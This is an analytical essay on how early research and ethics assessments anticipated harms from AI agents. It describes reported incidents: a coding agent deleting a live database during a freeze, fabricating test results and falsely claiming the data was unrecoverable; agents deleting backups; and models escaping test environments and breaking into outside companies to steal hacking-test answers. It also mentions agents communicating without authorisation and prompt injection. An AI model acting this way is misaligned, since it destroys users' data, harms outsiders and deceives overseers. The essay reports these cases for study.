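The agent finds the second plan by checking a list of everything each action changes before adding that action. Deleting the file removes it from the disk, which would break the rule unless the file is on tape. So the agent can add a step that copies the file first, or look for something else to delete. If there is no tape drive and nothing else to delete, it refuses the request.

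Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb rules above the user's request and restore rules below it. Under a restore rule, an agent asked to print a compressed file expands it, prints it and compresses it again. But if the only way to carry out a request would leave a file expanded, the agent still carries out the request. Weld and Etzioni expected that tidying up would usually be easy, because people can undo most actions on a computer or in a kitchen.

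The method depends on strong assumptions, which they stated openly: the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, nothing else changes the world while it works, and every action has fully predictable effects. They called their rules an illustration, not the right way to design agents, and ended with a list of unsolved problems.

### The vase and the closed eyes

By 2016 many researchers were training agents through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described five kinds of accident that such agents could cause, including harmful side effects and "reward hacking", in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended.

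"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses one point per second. The direct route takes five seconds and breaks the vase, while the detour takes eight. The robot scores 5 points for the direct route and 2 for the detour, so it learns to break the vase because its designer didn't include a penalty for doing so.

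Taking off 4 points for a broken vase would solve this problem, since the direct route would then score only 1. But the designer would have to think of every other object the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. If the penalty compares the room with its original state, however, the robot will also resist changes people make, for example by closing a window that someone has just opened. Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

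"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated reward hacking with a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess. The robot can earn the reward by closing its eyes, because the designer wanted a clean office but could measure only what the robot's camera showed. The paper predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their surroundings became more complex, and it warned that an agent that found such a trick would have no reason to stop using it.

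They avoided superintelligence scenarios, which they thought could make the discussion needlessly speculative. SIENNA's researchers could have read this more ordinary version of the problem three years before they finished their work.

### Who is accountable for an agent

In *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability* (2011), the ethicist Deborah Johnson asked who would be accountable for such accidents. She imagined a powerful agent causing a disaster, such as a major power cut. The public demands an explanation and hears that no human is responsible, because the agent had learned to behave in ways nobody understands.

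Johnson argued that this conclusion would not follow from the technology. Her main example is a refrigerator, which seems to keep food cold by itself but also depends on a power grid, the people who maintain the grid, and an owner who pays the bill and shuts the door. People decide where the refrigerator ends and the rest of the system begins. In the same way, they can think of an agent as a separate, autonomous being or as one part of a system that people design and run. She recommended the second view because it keeps responsibility with humans, and she wanted engineers to adopt it while they were still deciding what to build.

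She considered the objection that this was premature because courts and legislators would deal with accountability once agents caused harm. She replied that early decisions shape what engineers build, much as requiring patients' consent changed medical research. But she conceded that abandoning the word "autonomous" might not be the only or best way to protect accountability.

Johnson and Merel Noorman argued more directly in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017) that if nobody can fairly be held responsible for an agent, it will be because people chose to release it without knowing how it would behave. This seems right, although it doesn't determine how to divide responsibility among the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the user.

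### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

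The agent then wrongly reported that Lemkin could not recover the data, but he recovered it himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that would return a project, including its database, to an earlier state.

The harm closely resembles the one in Weld and Etzioni's example, but the cause is less clear. Their agent deletes files because doing so achieves its goal. Fortune identifies no goal that deleting the database would have served. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked, but a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

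A freeze is a dont-disturb rule, and an agent built to Weld and Etzioni's 1994 design would have checked the delete command against it. Lemkin's instructions apparently influenced Replit's agent but could not block a command. The rollback served the same purpose as a restore rule, but it worked because Replit had built it into the platform, and the agent's false report made Lemkin less likely to use it.

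Replit's response supports Johnson's argument. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and worked on a mode that would let the agent plan but not act. People could have made all of these decisions before the accident. But Lemkin recovered the data, so the case does not show who would have had to pay for a permanent loss.

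### More deletions and some gamed tests

Replit's case was one of many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or exposed files. Agents overwrote files in 44 per cent of them, deleted files in 39 per cent and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17 per cent. Some wiped entire drives. In 42 per cent of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. These figures cover only reported cases, so they don't show how often agents fail. But they weaken Weld and Etzioni's expectation that tidying up would usually be easy, since nobody can take back a leaked password.

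*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a search for harmless requests that would lead agents to do damage. Without clear limits, some agents treated original files and backups as clutter and deleted them. Others loosened security settings too far when asked to make files accessible to a team.

*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes two cases from ordinary use. In April 2026, an agent trying to fix a problem it met during a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. Weld and Etzioni's rule, which requires at least one copy to survive, would have forbidden this too. In a case reported in August, an agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. This case is closer to the broken vase than the Replit case is, because the harm was the means of completing the task.

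There is also good evidence that models game their tests. Raghavan and Schneier report that in July, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated system, and the model escaped onto the internet and broke into another company's computers to steal the answers. Etzioni wrote in GeekWire in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed within about two weeks that AI under evaluation had broken into other companies. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models it was testing had tried to do the same. In each case, Etzioni wrote, people had told the AI to win a game, and it found an unexpected way to win.

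The developers had asked these models to hack something, so the results don't show that a bookkeeping agent would break into a bank. But a model that steals the answers appears to succeed without the skill the test was supposed to measure, which is the problem Amodei and colleagues warned about. The theft also did more harm than a robot closing its eyes, because it involved attacking an outside company.

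### Why the warnings were specific

Weld and Etzioni and Amodei and colleagues reasoned from how a goal-directed system works, so they did not need to forecast a product. Such a system searches for actions that lead to its goal or raise its score, and anything the designer left out of the goal has no influence on the choice. The system will therefore tend to choose a destructive action if it is quicker, and may find ways to raise its score without doing the work.

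In Brey's terms, these are generic issues. The engineers found only a few of them, as he would have expected, but described those few in enough detail for a reader to act on. A programmer who had read the 1994 paper would have known to check for a backup before letting an agent delete anything, whereas SIENNA's warning that agents might "take harmful actions" gives a programmer little guidance.

Practical experience probably helped as well. Etzioni was building agents that could issue Unix commands, including one that deletes files immediately. An ethicist who had never used such a system might have thought of privacy before file deletion.

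However, their success is easy to overestimate, because people looking back from 2026 will naturally remember the warnings that came true. Nobody has compiled all the warnings that engineers made about agents in the 1990s, so we can't calculate what share of them came true. Weld and Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. That forecast has failed so far, since companies have adopted agents widely even though the methods for controlling them are still unreliable.

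The theory doesn't fit today's agents perfectly either. The robot that breaks the vase has no information about the value people place on vases, but a language model was trained on a great deal of text about what people value and can explain why nobody should delete a live database. Some of the recent accidents may therefore have happened because the agent failed to apply what it had learned, rather than because it was indifferent.

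### What the warnings left out

The engineers didn't say when the problems they warned about would occur. The Replit deletion came 31 years after Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper and nine years after *Concrete Problems*. A software company reading the 1994 paper when it came out couldn't have known whether to prepare for such an incident within a year or decades later.

The papers also didn't identify the products where the problems would first matter. The 2016 examples mostly involve an office cleaning robot, but programmers using coding agents were among the first people to lose valuable data. A regulator who relied on those examples would therefore have inspected the wrong industry. Both papers dealt with accidents, so they were little help against an attacker who hides instructions in an email.

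The engineers' warnings apply to today's agents better than their remedies do. Weld and Etzioni's planner needs a complete list of what each action will change, but a language-model agent can write and run a new program whose effects nobody has listed, on a computer that other people are using at the same time. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to files. Without that knowledge, the agent cannot check the command against a rule.

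The general penalty for changing the environment is also hard to use with these agents. A user who asks an agent to reorganise a database wants it to make thousands of changes. The penalty would have to distinguish those changes from a single disastrous one, which requires the judgement that the penalty was supposed to replace.

Some other proposals from 2016 are easier to apply to software agents because they don't require a list of every possible effect. Amodei and colleagues suggested isolating an agent from the system that scores it, and planting weaknesses that would reveal an agent trying to cheat. They warned that isolation wouldn't catch every fault, and the model that escaped in July 2026 showed they were right.

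### Whether anyone used them

Several of the people who wrote the warnings now build agents. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah helped found Anthropic, and John Schulman was already at OpenAI in 2016. Etzioni co-founded Vercept, a start-up whose agent reads a user's screen and operates the computer. So some leading developers knew about these problems, but this doesn't show that they used the proposed remedies. Etzioni said in a 2026 interview with GeekWire that reliable AI was "still a ways off".

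Researchers developed these ideas further. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes work in reinforcement learning that penalises agents for making states of the world unreachable, or teaches them to recognise actions they can't undo. For language-model agents, it finds that researchers have mostly looked for side effects when testing a system, not when training it. Its own experiments suggest that training is difficult. Small models trained on examples of both good and bad actions did no better than those trained on good examples alone, and no version learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear.

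One common test uses a second language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the agent can make mistakes without damaging anything. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a sample request from such a test. A user asks the agent to delete files to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent should work out that it must keep the important ones. This is almost exactly the 1994 scenario, although the researchers may have thought of it independently, since clearing a disk is an obvious job to give an agent.

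Some recent work suggests a return to the earlier approach. Researchers have begun labeling agents' tools with what each tool can do and enforcing rules based on those labels. This resembles Weld and Etzioni's list of effects, but the check takes place outside the language model. Replit's separation of live and development databases works on a similar principle, though database engineers had recommended such separation for decades, so Replit could have adopted it without the earlier research on agents.

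Etzioni now favours external limits on agents. In his column series *Etzioni on AI*, he argues that better alignment, meaning training models to pursue the goals people intend, won't prevent the next break-in, and that developers should restrict what an agent can access. Such restrictions would have protected the database at Replit, but they would not fully solve the problem he raised in 1994, because an agent that frees disk space has to be able to delete some of its user's files.

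## Assessments of AI assistants and agents, 2023 and 2024

The engineers who warned about deleted files and broken vases had reasoned about goal-directed systems in general. By 2023, ethicists could also study early versions of the agents that companies planned to sell, such as AutoGPT, which called a language model repeatedly to work through a task. Three works from 2023 and 2024 assessed such agents before they were in common use. Only two or three years have passed, but some of the claims in these works are specific enough to check.

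### Four characteristics of agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treated agency as a matter of degree and named four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the extent to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the extent to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the extent to which it acts as if it were pursuing a measurable objective. Long-term planning is the extent to which its decisions depend on one another or on predictions about the distant future.

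Their example is a literature review. The table applies each characteristic to it.

| Characteristic | Search engine | More agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The user chooses the queries and the papers | The user names only the topic |
| Directness of impact | The user reads the results and writes the review | The system reads the papers and writes the review |
| Goal-directedness | It ranks pages for one query | It works towards a finished document |
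| Long-term planning | It handles each query separately | It uses one paper to decide what to read next |

Agency in this sense differs from autonomy. A factory robot may run for months without an operator, but it affects only the product in front of it, so Chan and colleagues call it autonomous without calling it an agent.

They argued that these characteristics could cause several harms. A system that plans far ahead to increase a metric can do damage slowly. For example, a video recommender trained to keep people watching for months has an incentive to change what they like. Agents also need less supervision, so institutions can hand them larger tasks, such as setting taxes. Each handover might look harmless, but together they could gradually leave people unable to govern themselves or even learn why a decision was made. The few companies with enough computing power to build the best agents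 would also become more powerful.

Chan and colleagues also expected reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task, as when a cleaning robot closes its eyes so that it sees no mess. In one boat-racing game, a program scored well by driving in circles and never finished the race. They thought more capable systems would find more ways to do this.

They argued that companies would keep building agents because agents save labour, and that armies would do so for fear of falling behind. They expected that pressure to deploy agents would overcome technical barriers or make companies ignore them. But they were more cautious than they needed to be in declining to predict that agents much more capable than the prototypes of 2023 would arrive soon.

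### Sixteen sets of questions from Google

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) was much broader in scope. It defined an assistant as an agent that people instruct in ordinary language and that plans and carries out actions for them, in line with their expectations. Of the 57 authors, 52 worked at Google.

Gabriel and colleagues called their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". They accepted that ethics has to be speculative when the technology doesn't exist yet, but wanted the speculation to rest on evidence about the technology, the people who use it and the institutions around it. They cited Collingridge to argue against waiting for certainty. Groups of specialists wrote the chapters and asked outsiders for comments. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledged that they had relied mainly on experts, without running experiments or involving the public.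 TechEthos had criticised Brey's method for the same reliance on experts.

The report covers the technology and the types of assistant first, then individual users, and then society. This order roughly matches Brey's levels, plus Hopster's fourth. The report raises 16 sets of questions, on subjects from manipulation and privacy to jobs and the climate.

Its account of alignment involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant could fail its user by favouring the developer, or harm society by doing exactly what the user wants. The chapter on trust separates confidence in an assistant's competence from confidence that it will act in the user's interests. A traveller might be right to trust an assistant to book a flight correctly but wrong to trust it to choose the cheapest one.

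Much of this is hard to score. The question "What new forms of persuasion might advanced AI assistants be capable of?" is useful to a designer, but it isn't a prediction, so it can't turn out to be wrong. The chapters on trust and cooperation contain more definite warnings.

### Companions, guardians and intermediaries

In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) looked five to ten years ahead. He thought critics of AI had split into those who saw only familiar harms and those who feared human extinction, and he wanted to examine the changes in between. He described three roles for agents, in the order he expected them to become widespread.

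The first role is the companion, which remembers everything its user has told it. Lazar compared a companion that a company runs on its own computers to a beloved pet that the company holds hostage. A new owner of the company could instruct the companions to nudge users towards particular political views.

An attention guardian is an agent that would choose what its user sees online. Social media companies now make this choice by tracking what millions of people click on. A guardian could instead ask its user what they want to see. Someone who always clicks on celebrity gossip but regrets it could tell the guardian to hide it, and nobody would need to collect data about everyone else.

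The last role Lazar considered was the universal intermediary, an agent that would operate all of a person's digital devices and services on request. Whoever shaped its behaviour would gain extraordinary power, because the agent would make some actions easy and others impossible. But if people could run such agents on their own computers, they would depend less on technology companies than they do now. Agents could therefore strengthen or weaken the platforms, depending on who controls them. This makes his argument conditional, like the warnings he defended in 2025.

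### When the company changes the companion

Lazar's warning that AI companions could be held hostage came true within 16 months, through an ordinary product update rather than a hostile owner. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model many people talked to in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days, then retired it in February 2026.

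The warning about political nudging has proved partly correct. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. In September 2025 The New York Times reported that later changes had moved Grok's answers on many political questions to the right. These cases show that a company can quickly alter a chatbot's politics, but not that users changed their minds. Most people also use Grok as a source of information rather than a companion.

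### Platforms and other companies' agents

Lazar, who had social media in mind, expected the big platforms to stop agents from browsing their sites on a user's behalf. The conflict he predicted arose over online shopping in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon said it had the right to refuse such agents, while Perplexity said that a user's agent should have the same access as the user.

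He was wrong about the order in which the roles would spread. Companions did become common early, and a third of the young people in Gallup's 2026 survey had used one. But agents that write software or do office work, which are partial versions of the universal intermediary, spread before attention guardians did. Companies can charge for an agent that does someone's work. Few have tried to sell a guardian, possibly because reducing the time people spend online would cost advertisers money.

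The broader claim that agents will give their makers great power is too vague to score. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said they would not influence its answers. The advertisements give the company a financial interest in what its users buy. Researchers could test whether this interest affects an agent's choices by giving the agent the same shopping task many times, with and without an advertiser's product, and comparing what it buys.

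### The flaw that did not keep agents off the market

In 2024 Lazar wrote that universal intermediaries were not yet possible because strangers could hijack them with instructions hidden in an email or a web page. He saw no easy solution, since requiring the user to approve every action would remove much of the benefit.

He was right about the flaw, as the 2025 case of Microsoft 365 Copilot showed. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, but it had been selling a general-purpose agent since July. Chan and colleagues predicted this better, since they had expected companies to ignore some barriers rather than wait for a solution. An assessor who assumes that a known danger will delay a product may therefore give regulators too little time.

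### Over-reliance

Gabriel and colleagues warned that people might trust assistants too much and come to depend on them. There is some evidence of misplaced trust. The consulting firm Deloitte used AI to help write a report for the Australian government that contained invented references, and in October 2025 it agreed to refund part of its fee. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that even experts can misjudge how much AI helps them.

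Neither case involved an agent working alone for long. Anthropic published more direct evidence about its coding agent in February 2026. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking every action to watching for signs of trouble. The figures don't show whether they noticed the serious errors, so we can say only that the warning was probably correct.

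### Who answers for an agent's errors

In 2017 Deborah Johnson, whose refrigerator example appeared in the last section, and Mario Verdicchio wrote that the people who design computer systems control how those systems behave. Chan and colleagues disagreed, because developers of machine-learning systems give them goals without specifying how to achieve them. But they agreed that people are responsible for what the systems do, just as an employer who hires carelessly can be liable for an employee's actions without controlling each one. They warned that talk of intelligent machines could hide this responsibility.

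After its chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further, barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This part of the warning proved correct. But California's law removes only one excuse and does not settle how developers, deploying companies and users should share responsibility.

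### Agents acting on one another

Gabriel and colleagues predicted that assistants could serve each user well and still produce a bad result for everyone. Suppose 100 people in a town with 100 restaurant tables want dinner, and each person's assistant provisionally books three tables to give its user a choice. The first 33 assistants would take 99 tables, leaving one for the other 67 people.

Microsoft researchers found a related problem in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which AI agents traded with one another. The buyers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so sellers gained far more by answering quickly than by offering something better. If real markets worked this way, businesses would compete on speed and neglect quality. But there is little evidence so far of such failures between ordinary users' assistants outside simulations.

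*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, August 2026) described "unauthorized communication" in OpenAI's research systems, including a message board that emerged there, and "an ecosystem of misalignment". Gabriel and colleagues were mainly concerned that agents working for different people would fail to cooperate, whereas OpenAI's problem was apparently that agents working for one company communicated when they should not have.

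### Agents that left their test environments

The message board was part of the background to a break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and stolen the answers to a hacking test. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI later said that an internal research model was mainly responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but found it "mind-blowing" that the models had done this without human direction.

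The disclosure led Anthropic to examine more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, the earliest in April, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Two of the organisations told Anthropic that they hadn't noticed. The effects were limited, but a model reached a live database in one case, and 15 outside systems downloaded a harmful program in another, as Alspach reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. In September, Muncaster reported a fourth case in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

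These events support two of the earlier forecasts. Chan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more dangerous as systems gained agency, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models that used unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. Lazar expected agents to make autonomous cyber attacks possible. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which people chose the targets, had already largely confirmed this.

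Lazar added that such an attacker "wouldn't be a 'rogue AI' worthy of science fiction". He was thinking of attackers that somebody designs. In July the models attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and the programmer Simon Willison titled his account *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

### Pauses and planned investigations

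On 18 August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that its next model might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited internet access, even though the company had already started to strengthen its safeguards.

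OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the European Commission documents, but its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies keep their models in environments that the models can't break out of. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, and could lead to fines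 of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The EU's AI Act may not apply to models that escape from testing, an issue raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company is acting in the real world, though its developer never meant to test it there. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far.

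Chan and colleagues had identified this gap three years earlier, writing that the draft Act regulated uses of AI but not the development of agents, which could be "intrinsically high-risk". This might have been the most useful claim in the three works for a legislator, because Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the text.

### Harm before any product exists

None of the three works clearly predicted that a test would harm outsiders. Chan and colleagues came closest with their remark about development, but the harms they described in detail come from systems in use. They recommended small experiments and simulations to discover harm before release, and cautioned only that such tests might miss something. Gabriel and colleagues worried that companies would deploy assistants with too little testing. Lazar discussed tests of models' moral judgement, but not the harm a test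 might do.

Their advice was reasonable, since skipping the tests would have been worse. As Anthropic said, developers test a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". But testers have to let an agent try to break into computers to find out whether it can, and a mistake in the test environment can then expose other people's computers.

A method organised by product and use is awkward to apply to an internal research model. The forecasts and company plans that Brey recommends describe what customers may buy, and such a model has no customers. An assessor following the method could have listed many problems with office assistants and shopping agents without considering the models used inside the laboratory.

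The method can still include testing if the assessor knows to look for it. Every developer of powerful agents has to test them, so escape from a test is arguably a generic issue at the technology level. A test also resembles an application, because particular people run a system for a particular purpose. Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg during a test in 2018, so assessors already had a prominent example of harm to an outsider before a product went on sale. An assessor could list the stages of a system's life, from training and testing to staff use and release, and ask who might be hurt at each one. OpenAI now divides its safeguards in a similar way.

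Ibo van de Poel's conditions for social experiments, which include containing hazards and informing the people involved, fit these cases better than Brey's levels do. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure did not know anything had happened to them, so they could not object or protect themselves.

### Influence on documentation, identification and law

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public database that records what agents are made of, what they are for and how their developers manage risk, cites Lazar's essay. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise software agents, cites Chan and colleagues. These citations show that people read the works, but not that the works changed the database or the study.

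The link is more direct for identification. In 2024 Alan Chan, the 2023 paper's first author, proposed that agents carry identifiers so that people affected by an agent could find out what it was and who was responsible for it. Some companies have since adopted a version of this idea. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, signs its requests to websites so that they can recognise it. But website operators had wanted to recognise automated visitors long before 2023, so this may owe little to Chan's research.

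Such identification is still limited, as events in July 2026 showed. According to Willison, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had breached its systems, but did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. An identifier attached to an agent's normal requests might not help in such a case, because an agent that has left its test environment may not be using the software that adds the identifier.

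There is no good evidence that the works changed any law. California's ban on blaming the AI matches an argument by Chan and colleagues, but lawyers and philosophers had made the same argument for decades. The AI Act kept its exemption for research despite Chan and colleagues' warning about development.

### The advantages of working for a developer

Gabriel and colleagues had better information than most ethicists. In December 2024, eight months after their report appeared, Google announced Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser. People who work for a company may know what it is trying to build, so they deserve less credit than outsiders for foreseeing its products. Gabriel and colleagues still needed judgement to work out what might go wrong, and readers benefited from having their account early.

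Their position may also have affected which subjects they emphasised. Chan and colleagues and Lazar, who mostly worked at universities, treated the power of technology companies as a central problem. None of the 16 sets of questions from Google is specifically about that power, although the report's account of alignment includes the possibility that a developer benefits at its users' expense. The difference could be a coincidence, since a report on assistants can be organised in many ways, but it is a good reason to compare assessments by insiders and outsiders.

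Insiders should have been best placed to foresee harm from tests, because their colleagues were running them. Yet the executive summary of the Google report calls for more evaluation without mentioning that an evaluation could hurt someone. Their greater knowledge of the technology did not help, because nobody had thought to ask whether testing could cause harm.

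## How far ahead an assessment of AI can see

Within about two years of the 2023 and 2024 assessments, companies began selling agents like the ones they described. In his 2025 essay, Lazar considers how much further ahead ethicists can usefully look. He argues that this depends less on the number of years than on how closely future AI, and the society using it, will resemble what people can study today. It also depends on knowing roughly which capabilities are coming, and the record of recent forecasts shows that these are hard to predict.

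### When early assessment is worth the trouble

Lazar argues that if a new technology is likely to do serious harm before anyone can develop adequate remedies, people should reduce the danger while they are designing it. He thinks anticipatory ethics is especially useful under four conditions:

- Technical progress is fast.
- Discoveries could reach the whole of society soon after researchers make them.
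- The best and worst possible outcomes are far apart.
- People have ways to influence the outcome in advance.

Lazar believes AI meets all four. As evidence of fast progress, he recalls that in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as superhuman in a few narrow areas and helpless outside them. By 2025 a single model could write, converse and increasingly act in almost any field. Early language models used as much computation to choose between "a" and "the" as to choose the word that decided an argument, and they could not easily reverse a bad choice. Newer "reasoning" models can use more computation on hard steps and change their approach.

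The outcomes he mentions are economic growth ten times faster than today's, upheaval in work, and a lasting advantage for hackers over the people defending computer networks. This condition is easy to meet, because people can imagine a best and worst case for almost any powerful technology, as they could for nanotechnology in 2003.

Lazar thinks ethicists have more influence over AI than they had over nanotechnology, cloning or medicine, where they could advise scientists on whether to proceed but could rarely change the product. The developers of an agent decide how secure and trustworthy to make it, and an ethicist can suggest good uses as well as warn about bad ones. The contrast seems overdrawn, because outsiders could influence nanotechnology too, as the EU's labelling rules for nanomaterials show, and a few companies control most of the means of influencing AI, so an outside ethicist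 has to persuade them.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Lazar calls the condition about speed contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even powerful inventions spread slowly, because companies have to turn them into products and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories. If AI spreads at a similar pace, legislators can see what happens before they respond.

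Lazar replies that AI can reach billions of people through a software update. Microsoft and Amazon have put new models into Copilot and Alexa, which people already used. Google's founders needed about five years to bring their search method to hundreds of millions of people, but by 2010 Facebook could take a research result from a conference to 700 million users within months. He accepts that some uses will spread more slowly.

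AI abilities can become available before people use them widely. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that people used AI for only 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, and he sees no large effect yet on GDP or employment. Governments may therefore have time to respond to harms that build up through the economy, but they have less time for harms that a single system can cause. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face when OpenAI's models broke into it during a test, and one of those models had not been released.

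### The technological horizon

Lazar uses the term "technological horizon" for the limit of the futures that people can understand reasonably well from present AI systems and institutions. An assessor who stays within it considers only AI that plausibly extends today's systems, and assumes that laws, markets and customs stay roughly as they are. For example, we can work out a good deal about how an agent that reliably books holidays would affect travel agents under current consumer law, but we could say very little if both the agent and the economy were unknown. The limit is also practical, because researchers can experiment on existing systems and change them, but the only way to influence a purely imaginary system is to stop the research.

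Within the horizon, Lazar advises ethicists to identify particular hazards and opportunities rather than predict how everything will turn out. He describes several possible futures for agents based on language models. The agents might stall, giving impressive demonstrations but failing too often in ordinary use. They might learn to use a computer as well as a competent person, or surpass people at everything. He wants to know what each future would make easier or harder, given the society in which companies would release the agents. He does not rank the futures by likelihood.

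This advice is meant to avoid technological determinism, the belief that a technology's properties determine its effects on society. Lazar says earlier writers made this mistake when they predicted that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, or that targeted advertising would control them like puppets. They could more safely have said that personalised feeds make it easier to avoid opposing views, and then asked how a designer could counteract this.

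But someone eventually has to make an overall judgement. Suppose agents make it cheaper for tenants to challenge rent increases and for landlords to file evictions. A housing minister who reads about the opportunity and the hazard separately still doesn't know whether tenants will be better or worse off. Lazar recommends combining ethics with social science. That could produce an estimate, but it would be the kind of prediction he wants ethicists to avoid.

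### Hype and distraction

Some critics accuse anticipatory ethicists of helping AI companies advertise, much as Nordmann thought ethical debate made promises about nanotechnology more credible. The historian Lee Vinsel calls criticism that exaggerates a technology's power "criti-hype".

Lazar answers that a conditional claim about what would follow from a capability "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype". This is too strong, because journalists and readers often drop the "if", as Nordmann pointed out. Lazar's own question also requires prediction. He asks about capabilities that "plausible extensions of today's AI systems might realistically acquire", so the assessor has to decide what is plausible and realistic. His better reply is that calling evidence of progress "hype" doesn't refute it, because a claim can suit a company and still be true.

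Other critics extend Nordmann's point about scarce attention, arguing that concern about future AI distracts from the people whom AI is harming now. Lazar calls this "wrong on every level", but he also says that concern about one problem may either help or hinder concern about another, and that only evidence can show which. His argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, since the critics may be right in some cases. He agrees with a related criticism, that writers who consider only human extinction give no guidance for the likelier futures in which people survive but society changes permanently.

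### Two tests for transformative AI

Lazar defines transformative AI as AI that rapidly changes nearly every part of society and has unprecedented capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. One example would be an agent that could fill a whole job, not just complete tasks, and perhaps set its own goals. He proposes two tests for whether ethicists can study such AI in advance: whether it will arise from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look much as it does now when developers build it. He thinks the work is feasible and urgent if both answers are yes, and neither feasible nor urgent otherwise.

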